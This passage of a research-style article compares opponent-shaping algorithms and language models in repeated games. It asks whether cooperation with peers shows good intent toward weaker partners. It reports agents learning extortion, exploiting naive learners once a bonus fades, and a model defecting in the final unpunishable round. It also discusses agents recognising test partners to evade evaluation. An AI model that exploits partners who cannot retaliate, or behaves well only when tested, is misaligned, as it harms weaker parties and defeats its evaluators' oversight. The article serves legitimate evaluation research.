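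In the stag hunt, two DUOS agents averaged 3.79 out of a possible 4. A naive learner earned only 2.49 with DUOS, compared with 3.94 with M-FOS. DUOS itself earned 3.36 with the learner, while M-FOS earned 3.93. Both players do best in this game by hunting stag together, so DUOS had nothing to gain in the long run from lowering its partner's payoff. A rule trained on the stag hunt scored higher in the tournament, which suggests that behavior learned in the prisoner's dilemma caused much of the loss.

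### Is the averaged credit responsible?

Lee and colleagues also trained a version of DUOS only against copies of itself, again with averaged credit. Starting from random strategies, its agents reached full cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma within about ten matches. With averaged credit, they didn't need the practice with naive learners that M-FOS and COALA-PG agents needed.

This doesn't prove that the main version of DUOS needed averaged credit. Naive learners made up 40% of its basic training, so it could also have learned to cooperate by extorting first, as COALA-PG agents did in mixed groups. A direct test would train DUOS on the same mix of partners but credit each copy only with its own payoff.

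### Best Response Shaping: removing the cooperative term

*Best Response Shaping* (Aghajohari, Cooijmans and colleagues, 2024) came closer to such a test. It trained an agent against a "detective", a partner that approximates the best response to the agent's strategy, to guard against partners that keep learning for longer than LOLA looks ahead. In the Coin Game, the detective is a neural network that simulates how the agent would react to different moves and chooses its own moves accordingly. The shaping term in the agent's gradient is the effect of the agent's strategy on the detective's choices.

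The agent also trains against a copy of itself, using updates that account for the effect of changing both players at once. Aghajohari and colleagues prove that, in symmetric games, this is equivalent to having the two copies share their rewards. They added this self-play because an agent that trains only against a rational partner learns to rely on that partner tolerating some defection.

They then trained agents without the self-play part. In a six-round prisoner's dilemma, agents trained with both parts learned tit-for-tat. Agents trained without self-play learned the same responses but defected on the first move.

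In a six-round game where each player gets -1 per round for mutual cooperation and -2 for mutual defection, the best response to tit-for-tat is to cooperate for five rounds and defect in the last, when the agent can no longer retaliate. The same response is best against an agent that opens with defection and then copies its partner's previous move. Against a partner that responds this way, the agent gets -8 with tit-for-tat and -7 if it opens with defection. But two agents that both open with defection defect in every round and get -12 each, while two tit-for-tat players get -6 each. Opening with defection therefore gains the agent one point against a best-responding partner and loses it six against a copy of itself. Only the self-play part of the training makes the agent take that loss into account.

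When Aghajohari and colleagues calculated payoffs exactly instead of sampling games, the agents trained without self-play learned the kind of extortion that Press and Dyson described.

The Coin Game gave a similar result. Agents trained with self-play earned 0.33 a step with each other, almost the 0.34 that two unconditional cooperators earn, and they also cooperated with an unconditional cooperator. Agents trained without self-play did not cooperate with each other and exploited the unconditional cooperator. This comparison used three training runs of each kind of agent, and the two kinds had different learning rates. The six-round game used ten runs of each, with the same learning rates for both.

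Training with shared rewards alone would produce agents that always cooperate, as Aghajohari and colleagues point out, and anyone could exploit them. Training against the detective gives the agent a reason to punish defection. The agent's fair treatment of unconditional cooperators may be a side effect of self-play, because such a partner behaves just like a cooperative copy. DUOS, by contrast, was rewarded in training for exploiting unconditional cooperators, so it had a reason to learn to distinguish them from cooperative copies of itself.

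### Reciprocators: a bonus for returning favours

Zhou, Hong and Kao (2024), in *Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents*, changed the reward itself. Their agent, the Reciprocator, estimates how much each move helps or harms the other player, compared with the move that the player making it would usually choose. It keeps a running balance, which goes up when the partner helps it and down when it helps the partner. At every step it receives its normal payoff plus a weighted bonus:

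bonus = balance × effect of the agent's move on the partner

With a balance of +2, the agent gets a bonus of 2 for a move that helps the partner by 1 and a penalty of 2 for a move that harms the partner by 1. With a balance of -2, the signs are reversed, so the agent gains by retaliating.

With the same payoffs as the original LOLA experiments, a Reciprocator earned -1.03 against a naive learner, and the learner earned -1.06. Two Reciprocators playing each other also earned -1.06 each, so the naive learner did as well against a Reciprocator as another Reciprocator did. M-FOS earned only slightly more than the Reciprocator it played, -0.98 to -1.06.

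When Zhou and colleagues used sampled games instead of exact payoffs, the equal treatment was intermittent. In a run they describe as representative, the Reciprocator first learned something like tit-for-tat, and the naive learner began to cooperate reliably. Once the Reciprocator expected this cooperation, it no longer counted as a favour, and the bonus faded. That left the Reciprocator mostly maximising its own payoff, so it began to exploit the learner. Each defection counted as a debt to the learner, so the bonus began to penalise further defection. The Reciprocator went back to cooperating, and the cycle repeated.

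Exploitation appeared whenever the bonus weakened, which is good evidence that the bonus caused the fair treatment. The design also has a weakness, because its formula gives no credit for cooperation to a partner that has always cooperated, which leaves the most dependable partners with the least protection.

Zhou and colleagues anticipate the objection that giving both players a bonus turns the dilemma into a cooperative game. They answer that the bonus encourages shaping, which can take a cooperative form, and does not reward cooperation for its own sake. This answer is partly right, since the bonus also rewards retaliation. But an agent with this bonus is no longer maximising only its payoff in the game, so its cooperation isn't evidence of what self-interest alone would produce.

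In Lee and colleagues' tournament, however, the Reciprocator scored 1.08 and a naive learner 1.93, on the scale where mutual cooperation scores 3. They used the released program because it passed their test of shaping in all eight runs, while the formula as published passed in none. Their matches were also short, so the near-equal scores reported originally may depend on the original set-up.

### Two methods that use the partner's payoff differently

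The shaping term in Advantage Alignment, the method behind the reciprocating language models, is a product of the two players' advantages. *Advantage Alignment Algorithms* (Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) derives the term by assuming that the partner chooses an action more often the better it expects that action to turn out. As in LOLA, the term includes the partner's payoff because the agent can use it to influence the partner. This term can also reward retaliation, whereas averaged credit always counts the partner's payoff positively.

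Duque and colleagues prove that LOLA's shaping term, under certain conditions, also contains products of the two players' advantages. This suggests that Advantage Alignment is closer to LOLA than to DUOS. But Duque, Ciuca and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* that Advantage Alignment systematically steers learning towards equilibria that are better for the group. A method can therefore favour cooperation through its update rule even if each agent's reward is purely its own.

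In the original experiments, Advantage Alignment agents learned something close to tit-for-tat in the prisoner's dilemma. In the Coin Game, they cooperated with each other and with an unconditional cooperator, and an unconditional defector could not exploit them. They would have earned more by taking the unconditional cooperator's coins, but like the language models, they had trained with partners that used the same method.

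*LOQA* (Aghajohari, Duque et al., 2024) tested self-play in a closely related method. LOQA agents trained without self-play performed almost as well in the Coin Game as those trained with it, but cooperated somewhat less with each other. In Best Response Shaping, by contrast, removing self-play led to extortion. This may be because LOQA's shaping term already teaches reciprocity between learners, while training against a best responder rewards an agent for demanding more.

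Lee and colleagues could not reproduce the prisoner's dilemma results of either Advantage Alignment or LOQA. None of their six Advantage Alignment runs learned the expected strategy, and only one of six LOQA runs did. Duque and colleagues had not released code for that experiment, so Lee and colleagues had to rebuild it, and the failure may come from their version.

In *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation*, Morri, Abusitta and colleagues (2026) build concern for the partner into their agent more explicitly. The agent estimates each action's long-run value to itself, then adds a second estimate from the same value function with the two players' places swapped. The sum roughly measures the pair's total payoff, and the agent can calculate it without seeing its partner's rewards.

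Two agents of this kind quickly learned to cooperate. But a naive learner trained with PPO exploited the cooperative agent without any shaping. In a prisoner's dilemma where each player gets 1 for mutual defection and 3 for mutual cooperation, the naive learner got 3.7 a round and the cooperative agent got 0.7.

Morri and colleagues then gave the agent a second policy that subtracts the partner's estimated value instead of adding it. The agent switches to this policy for a fixed number of steps when its partner's moves have been worse for it than expected, and then returns to cooperating. The naive learner learned to cooperate when paired with this version, and the pair earned 5.99 of a possible 6. Only mutual cooperation gives the pair that much, so each player must have earned about 3. The researchers designed the switch, so the agent did not discover this form of reciprocity by pursuing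 its own payoff.

### Reading motives from self-play scores

On a scale where mutual defection is 0 and mutual cooperation is 1, very different training objectives lead to nearly the same score in self-play:

| Method | What self-play training rewards | Score with a copy |
|---|---|---|
| M-FOS | Own payoff | 0.99 |
| DUOS | Average of both payoffs | 0.97 |
| LOLA | Own payoff after the partner's predicted learning step | 0.96 |
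| Reciprocator | Own payoff plus a bonus for returning favours | 0.94 |

These scores are too close together to tell which objective an agent was trained on, and their order doesn't help, since an agent trained on its own payoff ranks first. A high score shows that two agents can sustain cooperation, but that cooperation could come from learned reciprocity, a shared reward or a bonus.

Averaged credit need not reflect any concern for the partner. Lee and colleagues note that when both copies follow the same rule in a symmetric game, raising the average payoff is the same as raising the expected payoff of either copy. A designer who cared about only one of the agents, but knew that its partner would run the same rule, would therefore choose the same training. Averaged credit also gives DUOS no incentive to treat a naive learner well.

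Experiments that change the training reveal more about these agents than their scores do. The Best Response Shaping agent turned out to be an extortioner when trained without self-play, and the Reciprocator turned out to exploit a reliable partner once its bonus faded. Both had looked like ordinary tit-for-tat players while the added incentive was in place.

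## Does cooperation with peers show good intent toward weaker agents?

Someone who can't retrain an agent has to judge it by its behaviour. Often the only available record is of the agent playing copies of itself or partners of similar ability, and many shapers do well in those games. How much one can infer from such a record about an agent's treatment of weaker partners depends on how often an exploitative agent would produce the same record.

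### What an observation is worth

In this section, a benign agent is one that doesn't exploit weaker partners even when it could, and an exploiter is one that does. For good behaviour to be evidence that an agent is benign, benign agents must show it more often than exploiters do.

In a hypothetical population of 100 benign agents and 100 exploiters, 95 of the benign agents and 90 of the exploiters cooperate with their peers. Seeing an agent cooperate with a peer raises the probability that it is benign from 50% to 51% (95/185).

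Suppose the agents that passed then play a naive learner, and 90% of the benign ones and 10% of the exploiters treat it fairly. About 86 benign agents and 9 exploiters pass this second test, so an agent that passes both tests has a 90% probability of being benign.

Each pass multiplies the odds that an agent is benign by the ratio of the benign agents' pass rate to the exploiters', which is about 1.06 for the test with a peer and 9 for the test with a naive learner. An agent would have to pass 41 independent tests with peers to provide as much evidence as passing one with a naive learner. In practice even 41 wouldn't be enough, because an agent that cooperates with one copy of itself will nearly always cooperate with the next. Failing the peer test is more informative than passing it. 5 benign agents and 10 exploiters fail, so an agent that fails has a 33% chance of being benign.

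This conclusion depends on the assumption that 90% of exploiters cooperate with peers. If only 10% did, cooperation with a peer would by itself raise the probability of good intent to 90%. Crude exploiters do often fail to cooperate with each other. Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) had four language models write complete strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, some aggressive and some cooperative. Aggressive strategies by the same model cooperated with each other in between 0% and 41% of rounds, depending on the model, while cooperative strategies did so in at least 99%. M-FOS agents that had trained only against naive learners also did very badly with each other.

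But DUOS exploits naive learners and cooperates almost fully with copies of itself, and M-FOS training can produce agents of either kind. For exploiters that have trained with their peers, 90% is a reasonable guess.

### PrudentBot: a case with a proof

Programs that can read each other's source code don't have to estimate these rates. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) studies such programs playing a single round. The simplest are CooperateBot, which always cooperates, and DefectBot, which always defects. FairBot looks for a mathematical proof that its partner will cooperate with it, then cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise.

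FairBot obviously cooperates with CooperateBot and defects against DefectBot. It is less obvious what two FairBots do, since each is waiting for a proof about the other. The answer comes from Löb's theorem, a result in logic about systems that can reason about their own proofs. If such a system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", then it can prove P itself. The argument has four steps:

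1. Let P be the statement that FairBot cooperates with FairBot.
2. If a proof of P exists, FairBot will find it and cooperate, which makes P true.
3. Step 2 follows from FairBot's code, so the system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true".
4. By Löb's theorem, the system can therefore prove P. FairBot finds the proof and cooperates.

*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) uses this argument to show that two FairBots are in equilibrium. A program that switched to defecting against FairBot would only get defection in return.

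PrudentBot adds a second condition. It cooperates only if it can prove both that its partner cooperates with PrudentBot and that its partner defects against DefectBot. These are its results:

- **CooperateBot.** The first condition holds. The second fails, because CooperateBot cooperates with DefectBot too. PrudentBot defects.
- **FairBot.** FairBot defects against DefectBot, so the second condition holds. For the first, each program cooperates if it can prove that the other does, and Löb's theorem again turns this circle into a proof that both cooperate.
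- **Another PrudentBot.** PrudentBot also defects against DefectBot, so the same reasoning applies and both cooperate.

To prove that FairBot defects against DefectBot, PrudentBot has to assume that FairBot's system is consistent, because an inconsistent system can prove anything, including the falsehood that DefectBot cooperates. FairBot's system can't prove its own consistency, so PrudentBot checks its second condition in a slightly stronger system that includes this assumption.

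| | With a copy of itself | With the other program | With CooperateBot | With DefectBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **FairBot** | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates | Defects |
| **PrudentBot** | Cooperates | Cooperates | Defects | Defects |

FairBot and PrudentBot both always cooperate with their peers, so that cooperation is no evidence of which program is playing. They differ only in the match with CooperateBot. With the payoffs used for LOLA, PrudentBot defects and gets 0 while CooperateBot gets -3, whereas FairBot cooperates and both players get -1.

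Barasz and colleagues think PrudentBot is right to defect against CooperateBot. They imagine someone with a cold who is deciding whether to go out and infect other people. The virus could mutate and make its host much sicker but almost never does, so it is formally a CooperateBot, yet nobody would infect their friends to repay it. They add that if people cared about viruses as much as about their friends, the payoffs would change and the game would no longer be a prisoner's dilemma.

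That is a fair defence of PrudentBot as a player, but it doesn't make PrudentBot safe for weaker partners. Its second condition depends only on whether the partner would defect against a defector. Whether the partner's interests matter has no effect, so PrudentBot would treat a trusting person the same way as a cold virus.

The setting is artificial, as Barasz and colleagues acknowledge. It requires a perfectly reliable exchange of source code and possibly enormous computations. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) extends the approach to programs with limited resources.

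### Language models and partners that don't retaliate

No such proofs exist for language models, so researchers have to observe how they play. The most direct test is in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, in which 25 models played ten-round games against fixed strategies. The frontier Claude models (Sonnet and Opus, versions 4.5 and 4.6) always cooperated with a partner that always cooperated, and cooperated far less with one that always defected. Mutual cooperation earned each player 3 points per round and a lone defector got 5, so each of these models gave up 20 points over the match by never defecting against the partner that always cooperated.

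This is a good sign, but each of these models played that partner only once. An unconditional cooperator looks like tit-for-tat until its opponent defects, so for most of the match the models couldn't have known that defection would go unpunished.

The last round is a cleaner test. No partner can retaliate after it, and the prompt told the models how many rounds there were. These are cooperation rates averaged over several games and all the partners that each model faced:

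| Model | Round 9 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 55.6% | 56.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60.9% | 32.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 54.1% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 47.1% | 1.5% |

In round 9, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro behaved almost identically. In round 10, the final round, Gemini 3 Pro defected against everyone, including partners that had never defected. Claude Opus 4.6 played as before, which could reflect some concern for its partner or just a failure to recognize that defection in the final round can't be punished. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

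Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, ran seven tournaments in which successful players multiplied and unsuccessful ones died out. None of the players was an unconditional cooperator. The closest measure is what a model did after it had defected against a partner that cooperated. In the last tournament, three language models played each other, a random player and an algorithm that tries to infer its partner's strategy. These are the models' probabilities of cooperating in the next round:

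| Model | After both cooperated | After only the model defected | After only its partner defected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.2% | 15.9% | 9.1% |
| GPT-4o mini | 99.6% | 32.3% | 47.3% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 98.7% | 64.7% | 62.6% |

The models differ little in the first column but widely in the second. However, a model that keeps defecting isn't necessarily exploiting its partner, since it may expect the partner to retaliate.

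Changing the expected length of the game gave a clearer result. With these payoffs, cooperating with a partner that never forgives a defection is worthwhile only if the chance of another round is at least 50%. At 90%, Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 85.2% of the time and GPT-4o mini 87.6%. At 25%, Gemini's rate dropped to 2.2%, while GPT-4o mini's rose to 95.7%. Gemini took over most of the population, and GPT-4o mini died out by the third of five phases. An observer who had seen only their similar behaviour in the long games could have predicted very little about what each would do once defection became safe.

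Summary scores can hide unequal outcomes too. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (Lekeas and Stamatopoulos, 2026) measured how far four open models' choices were from equilibrium in 50-round games. In matching pennies, the equilibrium is to pick heads or tails at random, each half the time. Pairs of larger models scored within 0.04 of a perfect 0, yet the player in the first seat gained up to 64 points. The models were alternating between heads and tails, which produces the right frequencies but is easy to predict.

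The models were probably not using a strategy for beating weaker partners, since the advantage moved to the second seat in 11 of 12 pairings when they reasoned step by step. The payoffs were still lopsided, and an evaluator who looked only at the distance from equilibrium would have missed this imbalance.

The same experiments give another reason to be careful about treating cooperation with peers as a sign of good intent. In the prisoner's dilemma, the three larger models cooperated with copies of themselves in every round. When Lekeas and Stamatopoulos disguised the game and called the moves Circle and Square instead of Cooperate and Defect, the first player's cooperation rate fell to between 36% and 52%. Most of the drop came from the new labels, which shouldn't affect goodwill towards a partner.

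### Is "intent" the right word?

In the probability calculation, "benign" and "exploiter" describe what an agent would do with a partner it could exploit. We can predict and test that without assuming the agent has intentions, so the terms can apply even to a LOLA agent, which is a handful of numbers that a formula adjusts.

A more serious problem is that an agent may not have a fixed disposition. In the small model from earlier, the learning rate that LOLA assumes for its partner determines whether it learns tit-for-tat or extortion. The language models that Zúñiga Bolívar tested wrote aggressive or cooperative strategies depending on the prompt. The aggressive strategies cooperated with cooperative ones in anywhere from 3% to 63% of rounds. A test result therefore applies to an agent with particular settings and instructions, and it may not hold when those change.

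Weaker partners can also gain from an agent that has no concern for them. Naive learners did better with LOLA than with each other, and better with COALA-PG in CleanUp-lite than with older shapers. An unequal split therefore doesn't prove harm. The weaker agent's own payoff matters to it, as does whether that payoff would last if the shaper's interests changed. In the prisoner's dilemma, ShapeLLM's naive partner did not keep its payoff.

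### When an agent can't tell its partners apart

One good argument for trusting peer cooperation is that an agent must treat peers and weaker partners alike if it can't tell them apart. Barasz and colleagues prove a version of this for programs that consider only whether their partner provably cooperates with them. If such a program provably cooperates with FairBot, it must also cooperate with CooperateBot, because both partners look the same to it. PrudentBot can treat them differently only because it also checks how they would treat DefectBot.

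Agents that can't read source code can get similar information by defecting once and seeing whether their partner retaliates. As a rough calculation, suppose a match with LOLA's payoffs lasts N rounds, and each partner either plays tit-for-tat or always cooperates. The agent defects in the first round and cooperates in the second. If its partner retaliates, the agent keeps cooperating and ends up 1 point worse off than if it had cooperated throughout. If not, it defects for the rest of the match and ends up N - 1 points better off. On average, the agent gains from this test if more than one partner in N always cooperates. In a 100-round match, that means more than 1% of partners.

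Current agents can make this kind of inference. DUOS adapts to its partner using only the moves and its own payoffs. Singh (2025), in *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, found that language models noticed a change in their partner's strategy within a few rounds. In Payne and Alloui-Cros's tournaments, Gemini and the OpenAI models took the opponent's behaviour or likely strategy into account in about three quarters of the explanations they gave for their moves. The argument from indistinguishable partners is weak for an agent that remembers the whole match, though it works for a memory-one agent.

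Cooperation with peers shows at least that an agent can pass up an immediate gain. This is useful to know when choosing a partner of similar strength, and it rules out agents that always take whatever they can get now. But patience is enough to explain cooperation that protects the agent's own later payoffs, and patience alone gives it no reason to spare a partner that can't retaliate.

### More informative tests

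Testing an agent with partners that can't retaliate shows whether it cooperates out of patience or restraint. The partner could be a program that always cooperates, as long as the agent can find this out. Announcing the final round also works, as does changing partners after every round. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) compares a fixed partner with one that changes between rounds, and calls the moves Blue and Yellow, which avoids the problem with loaded labels. If an agent keeps cooperating when its partners change, its cooperation can't depend on the threat that any one of them will retaliate.

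An agent that does not exploit a partner that never retaliates may be restrained, or it may never have learned that defection would earn it more. This lack of experience may explain why the Advantage Alignment agents did not exploit unconditional cooperators in the prisoner's dilemma but took more than their share from cooperators in one of the bargaining games. Testing an agent in a second game, or training it further with partners that never retaliate, would help show which explanation is right.

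Testing an agent with an unconditional cooperator also can't show whether the agent will teach a partner to cooperate and then exploit it. That test needs a partner that learns, and preferably several with different amounts of foresight. M-FOS cooperated with copies of itself, but one version exploited LOLA, which is also a shaper. Where evaluators can see how an agent was trained, they should check whose payoffs counted toward its reward. DUOS was rewarded for its partner's payoff only when that partner was a copy of itself.

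The test also has to be long enough to catch an agent that cooperates at first and exploits its partner later. In the small model, one profitable plan against a naive learner was to play tit-for-tat for two episodes and then switch to (1/2, 0). During the first two episodes, both players average -1.38, and the agent looks no different from a fair one. From the third episode on, it earns -0.50 and its partner earns -2. COALA-PG agents behaved similarly with naive learners. An average over the whole match can hide this change, so evaluators should look at how the payoffs change over time.

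No match length is safe if the agent knows when the match will end, because it can wait until the last round to defect, as Gemini 3 Pro did in a ten-round match. An agent that can identify its partner from a few moves might also recognise a test partner that always plays the same way. Evaluators can make waiting harder by keeping the match length secret, and can make recognition harder by using naive learners that start from different strategies and learn at different speeds.
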